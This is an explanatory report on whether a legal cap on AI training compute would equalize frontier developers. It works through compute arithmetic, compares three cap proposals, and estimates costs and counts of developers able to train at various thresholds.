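# Would a hard cap on training compute equalize frontier AI developers?

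## What a training-compute cap is and why it might equalize developers

A training-compute cap is a rule against training an AI model with more than a stated amount of computation. Advocates of slower AI development like such caps because the most capable models have mostly come from the largest training runs, and runs that large need so many specialised chips that outsiders have some chance of checking them. *AI 2040: Plan A*, a policy plan, and several draft treaties include such limits.

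A cap would probably also change developers' relative positions. The leading company would have to stop at the limit, while the companies behind it could keep growing until they reached it too. By that reasoning, a cap would replace a single leader with a group of developers at the same level. If that happened, more organisations would hold systems at the highest permitted level, and any further agreement would need more signatories. This prediction rests on several assumptions, each of which could fail separately.

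### Training compute and why regulators measure it

An AI model is a large set of numbers, called parameters, that training adjusts as the model processes data. These adjustments require arithmetic, and each arithmetic operation is called a floating-point operation, or FLOP. A model's training compute is the total number of FLOP its developer used to produce it. These totals are so large that they are written as powers of ten. A run of 10^26 FLOP uses ten times as much compute as a run of 10^25.

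Training compute is a total number of operations (FLOP), while a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of the Nvidia A100 chip, which has a top speed of 312 trillion FLOP per second. In a week at that speed, it would carry out 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, likens the total to the distance a car has travelled.

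There are two usual ways to work the total out, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out both. One starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L the length of the run in seconds, H the top speed of each chip and U the share of that speed the developer achieves in practice. The other starts from the model, and works for the common design known as a dense transformer:

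C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data, counting repeats. Training a model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens therefore takes about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. A run of 10^26 FLOP would occupy about 26,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 days, assuming 989 trillion FLOP per second per chip and 50% utilisation, the values in one of the Commission's worked examples.

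People disagree about what counts toward the total. In 2024, Heim and Koessler would have counted only pre-training, the long first run over a very large body of data, because later fine-tuning usually added about 1%, and at most about 14%, in the large models they knew of. Reasoning models since then rely more heavily on the later stages. The EU's AI Act counts compute cumulatively, including fine-tuning and the generation of private synthetic data, but the European Commission excludes exploratory research whose only product is what the researchers learn. If a cap used that definition, a company that had reached it could keep running such experiments.

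Regulators chose training compute for practical reasons. A developer can calculate it from the model's design or from chip records, and can do so before training starts because large runs are planned in advance. A cloud provider can check the usage without seeing the model's design. Cost also rises with compute, so a high threshold spares universities and small firms. Heim and Koessler estimate that chip rental costs about $7 million for a 10^25-operation run and about $70 million for a 10^26-operation run, assuming an optimistic price and excluding staff and experiments.

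The most important reason to target training compute is that it correlates with capability. Researchers have found scaling laws that link more training compute to lower loss, or error in a model's predictions. Models with lower loss tend to be better at practical tasks, and more capable models tend to pose greater risks. None of these three links is exact, and Heim and Koessler call compute a very crude proxy for risk. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that rules based on a model's training compute may quickly go out of date because capability increasingly comes from the software around a model and the computing power used to run it. Frazier and Reddie (2025), in *Why Context, Not Compute, is the Key to AI Governance*, object that a small model in a sensitive setting can do as much harm as a large one.

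These critics are discussing regulation in general, but how closely compute tracks capability also matters for equalization. If compute determined capability exactly, developers with equal compute would have equally capable models. The looser the link, the more one developer can outperform another using the same number of FLOP.

### A cap and a reporting threshold

Most of the compute thresholds governments have set so far trigger reporting duties and do not limit how much compute a developer may use. Under *Article 51* of the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", which classifies it as a model with systemic risk. Its provider must then notify the European Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The provider may also contest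 the classification. A provider that meets these duties may train its next model with ten times as much compute. In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 set a similar threshold of 10^26 FLOP, for reporting only, but President Trump later revoked the order.

Under a cap, exceeding the compute threshold is itself a violation. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes regulatory systems with several tiers, in which developers take on duties above a lower threshold and may not develop models at all above a higher one. It mentions narrow exceptions, such as a multinational consortium working on AI safety or training runs with strong evidence that they are safe. A cap relies on the threshold more than Heim and Koessler think is justified. They want regulators to use compute as a first filter, then study the model more closely to decide what its developer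 must do.

The equalizing argument applies only to a binding cap, meaning one that stops a training run some developer would otherwise carry out. A cap set far above every developer's plans has no effect. A reporting threshold may slow the leading developer by requiring some paperwork and testing, but it leaves the developer's next run legal.

Not every proposed ceiling is measured in FLOP. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for common limits based partly on how well a model predicts text (The Straits Times, *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*, 2026).

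### Effective compute

Two developers can spend the same number of FLOP and get different results, because one has better methods. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) combines the amount of computation and the quality of the methods into one measure, effective training compute. In symbols:

E = C × A

C is training compute, and A is algorithmic efficiency relative to a fixed set of older methods, for which A = 1. If a developer's methods have A = 3, the older methods would need three times as much compute to match its training run.

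The lead of one developer over another is then a product of two ratios:

E(leader) / E(follower) = [C(leader) / C(follower)] × [A(leader) / A(follower)]

Suppose the leader trains with four times as much compute (C) as the follower and its methods are twice as efficient (A), so it has an eightfold lead in effective compute. If a cap holds the leader's compute where it is and the follower catches up to that level, the leader still has a twofold lead, because the cap limits C but doesn't change A.

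Meanwhile, A keeps rising for all developers, by roughly threefold a year according to the estimate adopted in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) distinguishes two ways to observe this rise, either as less compute needed for the same capability or as more capability from the same compute. Developers training at the cap would experience the second.

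The formula is a simplification because A depends on C. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports that most of the innovations it tested give small gains that are the same at every scale and total less than tenfold, while much of the historical improvement depends on scale. A technique that helps a lot at 10^26 FLOP may do little at 10^24, so a small developer's efficiency today is an uncertain guide to its efficiency after it has grown. The measured rate of progress also depends on which older method is used for comparison. Heim and Koessler point out that there is no agreed performance test for defining effective compute, and they advise regulators against using the measure. It is still useful for reasoning about a cap if its values are treated as approximate.

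### Four developers and a cap of 10^26 FLOP

In this invented example, a law caps training at 10^26 FLOP. The leading developer has already trained a model with exactly that much compute and was about to train a larger one. The largest runs of its three followers are 4, 10 and 100 times smaller. The last column uses the same H100 assumptions as before.

| Developer | Largest run so far (FLOP) | Growth needed to reach the cap | Chips for a 90-day run of the present size |
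|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 10^26 | none | 26,000 |
| 4× follower | 2.5 × 10^25 | 4-fold | 6,500 |
| 10× follower | 10^25 | 10-fold | 2,600 |
| 100× follower | 10^24 | 100-fold | 260 |

Without a cap, growth may not narrow the gaps between these companies. Heim and Koessler report that the compute used to train notable models grew about fourfold a year from 2010. If all four developers grew at that pace, each would train far larger models every year, but the leader would stay 4, 10 and 100 times ahead of the others. The cap stops the leader's growth while the followers keep growing, at least until they reach the cap. The gaps close because the followers catch up, and the leader keeps everything it already has.

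For all four to end up as equals, five things have to be true.

1. The cap binds the leader. It must really stop the larger run, which it fails to do if the limit sits too high or if the leader's project has an exemption. To test this, read the cap: its height, its scope and its exemptions.
2. The followers can afford runs of that size. The 100× follower has to find about 26,000 chips where it has so far needed 260, along with the power and the money. To test this, count the developers who could train at the cap.
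3. The followers keep growing until they reach it. A company that could pay for a run of 10^26 FLOP may still decline, for instance because it earns well enough from small, cheap models. To test this, estimate how fast followers would close the gap.
4. Nothing else separates the developers enough to matter. With C equal, the ratio of algorithmic efficiencies remains, and so do advantages that the formula omits, such as the computing power to run a finished model for many customers. To test this, find what would still separate developers at the cap.
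5. The cap stays in force long enough. If the law lapses, or if better algorithms make its limit too weak to be worth keeping, before the slower followers arrive, the leader pulls away again. To test this, work out how long a fixed cap holds against algorithmic progress.

The argument can succeed in part. If the cap never binds, nothing changes. But if only the 100× follower lacks the money to reach the cap, three developers end up at the limit and one well below it, which is still much more equal than before. For most real proposals, it is therefore more useful to ask how many developers a cap would bring together, how closely, and for how long than to ask whether it would equalize them.

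### The stalled frontier

The closest published account of this mechanism concerns a technical or economic limit rather than a government cap. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) considers what would happen if pre-training stopped producing better models, either because developers ran out of good training data or because the next increase in scale cost too much. At the time, there were reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had been disappointed by their latest large runs, and the top models had for some years clustered around the level of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Caputo calls the highest capability that pre-training alone can reach the "pretraining frontier", and expects other developers to reach it quickly if it is a hard limit.

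The argument that a cap would equalize developers starts from the fact that other groups, including open-source developers, had matched each leading model within a few months or years. If the leaders stopped advancing, these groups would catch up. Compute would also become easier to obtain, because the large companies would need less of the scarce supply of training chips and better hardware would lower the cost further. New firms would enter, some of them founded by researchers who leave established companies because they see a chance to get ahead. Investors might spread their money across many uncertain ventures instead of backing one or two giants. An industry with a few key players would become crowded and loosely organized, making it harder for regulators to monitor.

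Caputo also gives reasons to doubt this. Some new scarce good, such as chips specialised for running models, could replace training chips as the bottleneck, and the big companies could again buy more of it than anyone else. They could spend computing power on generating synthetic data or on letting models reason for longer before they answer. They could also automate part of their own research, turning compute into new ideas at a fairly predictable rate. Caputo thinks that even a hard ceiling on capability would not last forever, and that some company would probably find a way past it. AI capabilities have kept rising since the paper appeared, so the forecast of crowding has not yet had a clean test.

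The forecast's point about imitation applies well to a legal cap, because a leader that has to stop is as exposed to followers as one that cannot advance. Its point about cheap chips seems much less likely to hold. At a technical wall, extra pre-training compute helps the leader little, so the leader has a reason to stop buying chips. Under a legal cap, extra compute would still be valuable, and the law would forbid only one use of it. The leader may well keep its chips, and order more, for every use the cap still allows. The 100× follower would then be bidding for its 26,000 chips against the same rich competitor.

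Legal and technical limits also differ in enforcement. A shortage of data holds back every developer in every country without any need for inspectors, whereas a legal cap holds back only the developers the law reaches, and a later government can lift it. But a legal cap is better for followers in one respect, because the statute specifies the limit. A follower that needs to raise money can show investors exactly how large a training run it has to pay for. With a technical limit it could not do this, since nobody in 2025 could say where that limit was, or whether there was one.

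## Read the cap: its height, its scope and its exemptions

A cap's effect on the leading developer and on everyone else depends on terms that anyone can read before the law takes effect. A cap that makes the leader give up its largest model might bring every developer to the same level, while one with the same numerical limit that lets the leader keep that model might preserve the current ranking. Three proposals written since 2023 differ on whether the leader would have to give up its largest model, and on several other terms.

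### A treaty draft from 2023

In 2023, Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil drafted a treaty for a global compute cap. Member countries would ban AI systems, both military and civilian, above a "Moratorium Threshold", initially 10^24 FLOP. Systems between a "Danger Threshold" of 10^21 FLOP and that level would stay legal, but their developers and users would have to show that they followed safeguards such as security requirements, risk assessments and outside audits.

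The ceiling was low even for 2023. It was one-hundredth of the reporting threshold in President Biden's executive order that year, and the largest models of the day already exceeded it. The supervised band below it also starts very low. The 3.8-billion-parameter model from the earlier calculation, small by current standards, would be 75 times over the Danger Threshold, so a follower would need safeguards and audits for most of its growth toward the cap.

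The draft would require member countries to prohibit the possession and use of systems above the Moratorium Threshold, as well as their development. The ban on possession matters most to the leading company, which would have to withdraw its best model as well as stop building larger ones. It would then compete under the same 10^24 FLOP limit as everyone else. This would equalize developers by setting the leaders back, if governments could enforce it. They would struggle to enforce it on models whose parameters the public has already downloaded.

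The draft also defines FLOP too narrowly, as 32-bit operations, meaning arithmetic on numbers stored with 32 binary digits each. Developers now do most of the arithmetic in large training runs in 16-bit or 8-bit formats, which chips process faster. On a literal reading, most of a modern run would not count toward the limit, and a developer's lawyers would certainly notice. The drafters can hardly have intended this, and a conversion rule would fix it.

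### The exempt consortium

Miotti also worked on a companion idea, a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across a wide range of intellectual tasks. Only the consortium would be exempt from the cap.

Under that arrangement the companies at the limit might well become equal to one another, but the consortium would be ahead of them all and keep growing. If it started at the cap and increased the compute in its training runs fourfold a year, the pace at which the largest runs have grown historically, it would be using 64 times as much compute as any company after three years. The member governments might share control of the consortium equally, so the exemption could make countries more equal while giving one developer a monopoly.

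AI Futures Project's *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* lists the same design, a "CERN for AI", among the alternatives that deserve study. An international project would develop frontier AI, and regulation would keep all other projects substantially behind it.

The treaty draft does not mention the consortium, but it commits its members to negotiate over an international agency that would enforce the treaty and research highly powerful AI systems to learn how to control them. The draft leaves open whether the agency's research could include building systems above the threshold. If it could, the agency would play the same role as the exempt consortium.

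The case for the cap is that nobody knows how to build these systems safely, so the obvious objection to any such exemption is that an international body doesn't know either. A supporter could reply that governments can watch one project much more closely than a dozen rival ones. Even if they disagree about safety, both sides can agree that a cap with one exempt developer puts that developer ahead of the rest.

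### MIRI's agreement

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, four of its researchers (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) propose a coalition led by the United States and China. The agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, the same ceiling as in the 2023 treaty. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need advance approval, and inspectors would monitor them. Smaller runs would face neither requirement.

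To make the cap enforceable, the coalition would locate the world's AI chips and forbid anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The agreement would also restrict research into better training methods, which would otherwise keep raising the capability developers could reach under the cap.

MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* calculates that a cluster of 16 H100s would need 730 days to reach 10^24 FLOP, long enough that somebody might notice. By the same arithmetic, the cluster would pass 10^22 FLOP in about a week, so the lower threshold is much easier to evade. MIRI concedes that governments probably couldn't reliably monitor clusters of this size.

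A training run at the ceiling would cost around a million dollars. The ceiling is slightly below the compute used to train some models that were near the frontier in 2025, such as DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10^24 FLOP) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10^24), and far below the frontier itself. MIRI deliberately chose a low figure because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous system would take, and it would rather lose some useful AI than risk someone building such a system by accident. It acknowledges that a higher limit would be easier to police, since 100,000 chips are harder to hide than 1,000, but it gave this little weight.

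The agreement looks like the 2023 treaty with better enforcement, except in how it treats existing models. Under MIRI's terms, people could keep using any model that predates the agreement, including those trained with more than 10^24 FLOP. They could also continue to post-train these models (adjust them further after the first long training run) with up to 10^23 FLOP. A company with a model trained with 10^26 FLOP could therefore keep it, while no competitor could legally train another with that much compute.

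Scher and colleagues nevertheless count it as a drawback that their plan "cedes the U.S. technological lead". American companies would indeed give up the lead they would have built by training ever larger models, but they would keep their lead in finished models for as long as those models remained useful.

### AI 2040: Plan A

The third proposal, AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026), is the only one that aims for equalization. It is a year-by-year scenario of what its six authors think governments should do. In the scenario, the United States and China reach a deal in 2029, shortly before AI systems would have fully taken over AI research, and the world delays superintelligence until 2040. All AI research becomes public, and dozens of companies around the world catch up to the frontier.

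Compute grows enormously for most of the plan's scenario, even though the plan may seem to hold the leaders back by limiting their compute. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, a critique from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, quotes the figures from one of the plan's supplements. The world's stock of AI compute rises by about 0.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of five) a year from 2030 to 2033, and by 0.1 to 0.3 orders of magnitude a year from 2034 to 2040. By 2040 there is roughly 10,000 times as much compute as in 2030.

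The plan restrains software. Companies may look for new algorithms, but they must publish what they find, and a consortium of governments decides which are too dangerous to use. (Unlike MAGIC, this consortium is a regulator and doesn't train its own models.) Further gains in capability are supposed to come mainly from larger training runs.

The restrictions change over time. According to hardlyworking1's *Executive summary*, countries first declare their computing infrastructure, and the whole world stops all new training runs while governments negotiate. Training then resumes under what Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) calls a moving capabilities ceiling. Scott Alexander, who writes that blog, contributed some of the plan's text but speaks only for himself. In his account, the two governments raise the ceiling at the same time and rate, and companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic,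 Alibaba and DeepSeek train their models in data centres that both sides can inspect. The ceiling stops rising in the mid-2030s, at about the level of the best human experts.

In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote Plan A, said he expects followers to catch up because of two other parts of the plan, the slower pace and the open research. The slower pace means the leader advances less quickly, and publication removes much of its advantage in methods. Plan A's transparency addresses the gap in algorithmic efficiency (A), whereas an ordinary cap addresses the gap in training compute (C).

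The gap in C also shrinks, but because compute grows faster outside the United States. In Forethought's projections, the United States has 80% of the compute before the deal, China 8% and the rest of the world 12%. By 2040 the shares are 35%, 20% and 45%. The American advantage over China falls from 10 to 1 to less than 2 to 1, even though American compute grows more than 4,000-fold. Forethought worries about where this would leave China if the deal collapsed. The projections are for countries and don't show how each country's compute would be divided among its companies.

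Plan A is therefore weak evidence that a hard cap on training compute equalizes developers. The developers in its scenario do end up level, but through compulsory publication and a ceiling on capability, which an ordinary compute cap does not include.

The plan is also vague about how governments would decide what to allow. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical essay, argues that the plan covers in detail how to detect and punish violations but includes almost nothing about how the two countries would decide what counts as one. The essay quotes an episode set in 2031 in which a Chinese company makes progress on continual learning, which would let a model learn from small amounts of data while it is in use. Chinese regulators think this is fine, American regulators want a ban, and the two presidents bargain, threaten and yell at each other until China agrees to a ban that applies to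 both countries. Kokotajlo replied that the authors had debated how much structure to impose and decided to let governments handle such questions case by case.

Bans on methods matter for equalization because they hurt some developers more than others. In the episode, a company in the country that is behind finds a promising technique and loses the right to use it. The leader would face the same ban but lose less from it.

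### Height and existing models

The first question about any cap is how its limit compares with the largest training runs on the day it takes effect, not the day it is drafted. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected that about 10 notable models would exceed 10^26 FLOP by 2026, and more than 200 by 2030. On that projection, a cap of 10^26 FLOP would have been close to the frontier in the mid-2020s but would be an ordinary amount of training compute by 2030.

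In the earlier example, the leader is at 10^26 FLOP and its followers are 4×, 10× and 100× behind. A cap of 10^27 FLOP would let the leader increase its training compute tenfold before it had to stop, so the gaps would begin to close only after that.

If the cap is lower than the compute used to train the leader's existing model, the result depends on whether the leader may keep that model. The table shows the training compute of each developer's largest legal model, assuming that all followers can afford to reach the cap and choose to do so.

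| Developer | Cap of 10^26 | Cap of 10^24, existing models stay | Cap of 10^24, existing models withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^24 |
| 4× follower | 10^26 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 10^24 |
| 10× follower | 10^26 | 10^25 | 10^24 |
| 100× follower | 10^26 | 10^24 | 10^24 |

The middle and last columns show two proposals with the same ceiling. Under MIRI's terms, in the middle column, every developer stays at its current level. Even the smallest is already at the cap, so the old ranking becomes permanent. The last column follows the 2023 treaty, which makes all developers equal at a much lower level.

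When a low cap spares existing models, the smallest compute gap that a follower training from scratch can reach is the compute of the leader's old model divided by the cap. Here that is 10^26 / 10^24, or 100. Better algorithms could make up the difference, but at a threefold improvement each year this would take a little over four years, and MIRI's controls on research would slow or prevent it.

The extreme case is a complete halt, as in the opening pause in Plan A, when no developer can train anything new and followers therefore can't catch up by training. A cap lets followers catch up this way only if it is high enough for them to increase their training compute.

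Open models could soften the effect of letting old models stay. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B both have published parameters, and under MIRI's terms anyone could continue to use and post-train them. The 100× follower would do better to adopt one of these than to train its own model at 10^24 FLOP. Its distance from the leader would then depend on the quality of the open models released before the deadline.

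MIRI imagines its agreement taking effect one or two years after it is proposed. If companies expected such a law to protect any model they had finished by then, each would have a strong reason to train the largest model it could before the deadline. At a growth rate of fourfold a year, the leader's protected model could be 4 to 16 times larger than the one it had when the talks began. A cap could avoid this by protecting only models that existed on an earlier date, such as the day negotiations opened.

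### One run or everything a developer does

Most caps limit the size of a single model but not how many models a developer may train or how much compute it may own, which leaves large companies with an advantage.

The leader's 26,000 chips can train one model of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. Under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, they could train a hundred models in the same 90 days, while the 100× follower, with 260 chips, could train one. The leader could then make a hundred attempts and keep the best, or train a separate model for each of a hundred markets. MIRI's agreement would restrain this somewhat, since every run above 10^22 FLOP would need approval and inspectors would check that the run used only approved methods.

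A limit on each developer's total training compute would remove this advantage if it were the same number for everyone, but not if it were a percentage of each developer's compute. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that governments could start with something like a rule that companies use 80% of their compute to serve customers and 20% for research and development. The company with 26,000 chips would then have 5,200 for research, and the one with 260 would have 52. Such a rule might slow both companies down, but the ratio between them would still be 100 to 1.

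Post-training raises a similar problem. If a cap counts only the first long training run, a developer at the limit can keep improving its model in later stages, and the company with the most chips can do so the longest. The 2023 draft sets its thresholds by the compute required to develop a system, without specifying whether that includes post-training. MIRI gives post-training its own limit of 10^23 FLOP. For a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, that is an extra 0.1%, well under Heim and Koessler's usual figure of about 1% for fine-tuning. The old leading models would stay legal under this rule, but their owners could not improve them much. MIRI's summary does not explain whether several rounds of post-training on the same model would count toward one total. If they didn't, a developer could largely avoid the limit by running many rounds.

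Exemptions for particular uses deserve the same scrutiny. MIRI's agreement suggests exemptions for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology. A narrow model for steering cars probably wouldn't help its owner much in the general market, but an exemption for safety evaluations could help a large developer a great deal if it allowed the developer to train big general models to study them.

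### Which countries, and for how long

A cap in one country stops only that country's developers. If they include the leader, foreign followers can catch up and then overtake it. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might take around six months to catch up. If the United States and China both stopped and nobody enforced the rule elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably need a couple of years. In either case, the leading developers would be nearly equal for a short period before a new leader emerged.

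The 2023 treaty would enter into force 60 days after any two countries ratified it, so it could become law without binding a single leading developer. Scher and colleagues start with the two countries that matter most and aim to include all the others. Countries that stayed out would lose access to AI chips and chipmaking equipment, and the coalition would be prepared to disrupt their projects. Companies in those countries could not use the pause to catch up, so a broad cap of this kind might equalize members while widening the gap between them and outsiders.

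Plan A also begins with the United States and China. According to Rodriguez and Cox, it would later include every country with a major AI programme or an important part of the chip supply chain. Each government would regulate its own companies while the others verified what was happening. A lenient regulator could therefore give its developers an edge, unless the other governments noticed and objected.

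Followers need time to reach the cap and some confidence that it will still be in force when they do. A company that has to expand its training runs a hundredfold would be foolish to borrow the money if it thought the cap would disappear in a year. By contrast, if the leader expects a short cap, it can keep buying chips and prepare for a much larger run on the day the law expires.

None of the three proposals has a fixed end date. Under the 2023 draft, members would review the threshold at least once a year, and the planned agency could lift the ban if it found compelling evidence that people could build human-level AI safely. A member could also withdraw on six months' notice by citing extraordinary events. Scher and colleagues want the halt to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, potentially for decades. One possible condition for ending it is a globally monitored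 AI development project, so even their agreement might eventually give way to a single privileged developer. Plan A's scenario reaches superintelligence in 2040, but the pause at expert level could continue indefinitely if researchers had not learned to make more capable systems safe.

### The three proposals compared

In the table, "not specified" means the proposal leaves the point open, and "case by case" means the proposal has governments decide it later.

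| Question | 2023 treaty draft | MIRI agreement (2025) | Plan A (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| How high is the limit? | 10^24 FLOP, below the largest models of its year | 10^24 FLOP, below the largest models of its year | A ceiling on capability, which governments raise together |
| May larger existing models stay in use? | No, even possession is illegal | Yes | Yes during the opening pause, which stops new training; afterwards case by case |
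| Does it limit one run or a developer's total? | One system; total not specified | One run; total not specified | Case by case |
| Does post-training count? | Not specified | Yes, with a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP | Case by case |
| Whom does it bind? | Countries that ratify it, starting with any two | The United States and China first, then all countries | The United States and China first, then other countries with major AI programmes or chip industries |
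| Who or what is exempt? | Nobody in the text, though the agency's own research is not specified; the companion idea exempts one consortium | Carve-outs for safety evaluations, vehicles and medicine; details not specified | Case by case |
| When does it end? | When the agency finds that human-level AI can be safe; yearly reviews | When AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, perhaps after decades | Around 2040 in the scenario, later if safety problems remain |

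## Count the developers who could train at the cap

The followers in the earlier example can catch up only if they can pay for a training run at the cap. How many developers could do that depends mostly on how high the cap is, because a run's cost rises in proportion to its FLOP.

### What one run costs

The rental cost of a run is the number of chip-hours it takes, multiplied by the price of each hour:

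cost = C / (3,600 × S) × p

C is training compute, S is the useful FLOP per second from each chip, and p is the hourly rent for one chip. An Nvidia H100 in a large cluster might deliver 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second, about 40% of its top speed. At that rate, a run of 10^26 FLOP would take 69 million chip-hours.

EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives an H100 price of $2.95 an hour for 28 November 2026. The table uses that price and, for comparison, a round $2 an hour.

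| Cap (FLOP) | Cost of one run at $2 an hour | Cost of one run at $2.95 an hour | H100s needed for a 90-day run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | $1.4 million | $2.05 million | 320 |
| 10^25 | $14 million | $20.5 million | 3,200 |
| 10^26 | $140 million | $205 million | 32,000 |
| 10^27 | $1.4 billion | $2.05 billion | 320,000 |

(The earlier example had 26,000 chips at 10^26 FLOP because it assumed 50% utilisation.)

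The price is uncertain by perhaps a quarter in either direction. In mid-October 2026, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compared an index of actual transactions, at $2.74, with a median advertised rate of $3.53. At those prices, a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost $190 million and $245 million, respectively. Nvidia's newer B200 rented for $9.52 an hour in late November, so it would lower the cost only if it did more than 3.2 times as much useful work per hour as an H100.

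One public statement gives a rough check on the formula. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's to train", and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, estimates its training compute at 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. For that much compute, the formula gives $50 million at $2 an hour and $74 million at $2.95.

In the example with four developers and a cap of 10^26 FLOP, the 10× follower has been paying about $20 million for its largest run and the 100× follower about $2 million. Each would need $205 million for a single successful run at the cap. A company that could raise $2 million might not know how to raise a hundred times as much.

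The full cost is higher still, because the table leaves out failed runs, experiments, staff and data. A failure near the end of a run could nearly double the cost. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) assumes that 40% of AI compute goes to training released models and 60% to everything else, including experiments and serving customers. As a rough guide, a developer with the same split would need about $510 million of compute in total to support a $205 million run, though serving customers also brings in revenue. The split is disputed, and the paper mentions another model's estimate that training took 90% in 2024.

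Training at a fixed cap should become cheaper as chips improve, but some chip rentals became more expensive in 2026. According to Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026), customers renewing multiyear rentals of Nvidia's Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, agreed to pay up to twice their original rate.

### The 2023 pause letter as a test

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI labs to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The leading labs carried on, and their later training runs show roughly which developers could have reached a cap at that level if governments had imposed and maintained one.

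Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4 with 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. In the data that Kumar and Manning used, no model had passed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2022, and four had by the end of 2023. Epoch AI had found 24 by the end of 2024, and its list from mid-2025 has 33.

Only 12 developers made those 33 models. OpenAI made eight, Google six and Anthropic five. Inflection, Meta, Mistral, xAI and the Chinese company Z.AI (formerly Zhipu) made two each. Saudi Aramco, ByteDance, Huawei and Nvidia made one each. Grouping these models by training compute shows how quickly the number of developers falls as the threshold rises.

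| Training compute (FLOP) | Developers with a model at or above it by mid-2025 |
|---|---|
| 10^25 | 12 |
| 2.1 × 10^25 (GPT-4) | 8: Anthropic, ByteDance, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI, xAI, Z.AI |
| 5 × 10^25 | 5: Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI |
| 10^26 | 2: Anthropic, xAI |

The count in the bottom row is probably too low. Epoch AI gives no compute figure for eight of the models, all from OpenAI or Google, so the true number at 10^26 FLOP could be as high as four. Anthropic's place in that row depends on an estimate for Claude Opus 4 that Epoch AI labels speculative. When developers publish too little about a model, Epoch AI often infers its training compute from its benchmark scores. In a test on models with known compute, this method's estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, which could easily move a company across the GPT-4 line.

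Seven other developers therefore matched GPT-4's training compute in a little over two years. This supports the prediction that developers would gather at a cap, but a real cap would have changed the conditions under which they caught up.

The most important difference is that the followers were learning from a leader that kept releasing new models. After GPT-4, OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and its o1 reasoning model. Competitors could study each model's behavior, hire people who had worked on it and see what customers would pay for. If OpenAI had stopped at GPT-4, they would have had less to copy.

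They would also have had less reason to try. xAI trained Grok-2 with about 3 × 10^25 FLOP and then Grok-3 with about 15 times as much. For a company with that plan, a run at GPT-4's scale is a step toward a larger one. It is unclear how many investors would have funded Grok-2 if they had known Grok-3 would be illegal.

The test may also miss some followers. DeepSeek, for instance, is not on the list because it trained DeepSeek-R1 with less than 10^25 FLOP. The limit proposed in the letter was on how powerful systems were, but a count based on compute leaves out any developer that matched GPT-4 with a smaller run. A leader that had to stop might also have helped companies that were short of chips by renting them some of its own.

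A company that has trained at a given level of compute may not keep doing so. Inflection had two models above 10^25 FLOP, but it stopped competing at the frontier after Microsoft hired its chief executive and most of its staff in 2024. A count of every company that has ever trained at the cap will therefore include some that no longer compete at the frontier.

### Forecasts to 2028

Kumar and Manning forecast how many models will exceed various training-compute thresholds by the end of 2028. They start with the total compute the world will use for AI, which they expect to grow about 4.1-fold a year. That figure is a weighted average of the 6.3-fold growth they found in data on past training and another forecaster's estimate of 3.4-fold, which gets three times the weight. They assign 40% of the total to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028.

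Kumar and Manning next assume that the largest run each year uses between 5% and 50% of the training compute. They spread the training compute over models of different sizes according to the pattern of 2017 to 2023, when models within a factor of ten of the year's largest used about 90% of it. They then draw models of each size at random until the compute is used up, and repeat this 1,000 times with different values for the uncertain quantities.

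| Threshold (FLOP) | Median number of models by the end of 2028 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 165 | 103–306 |
| 10^26 | 81 | 45–148 |
| 10^27 | 27 | 9–56 |
| 10^28 | 3 | 0–8 |

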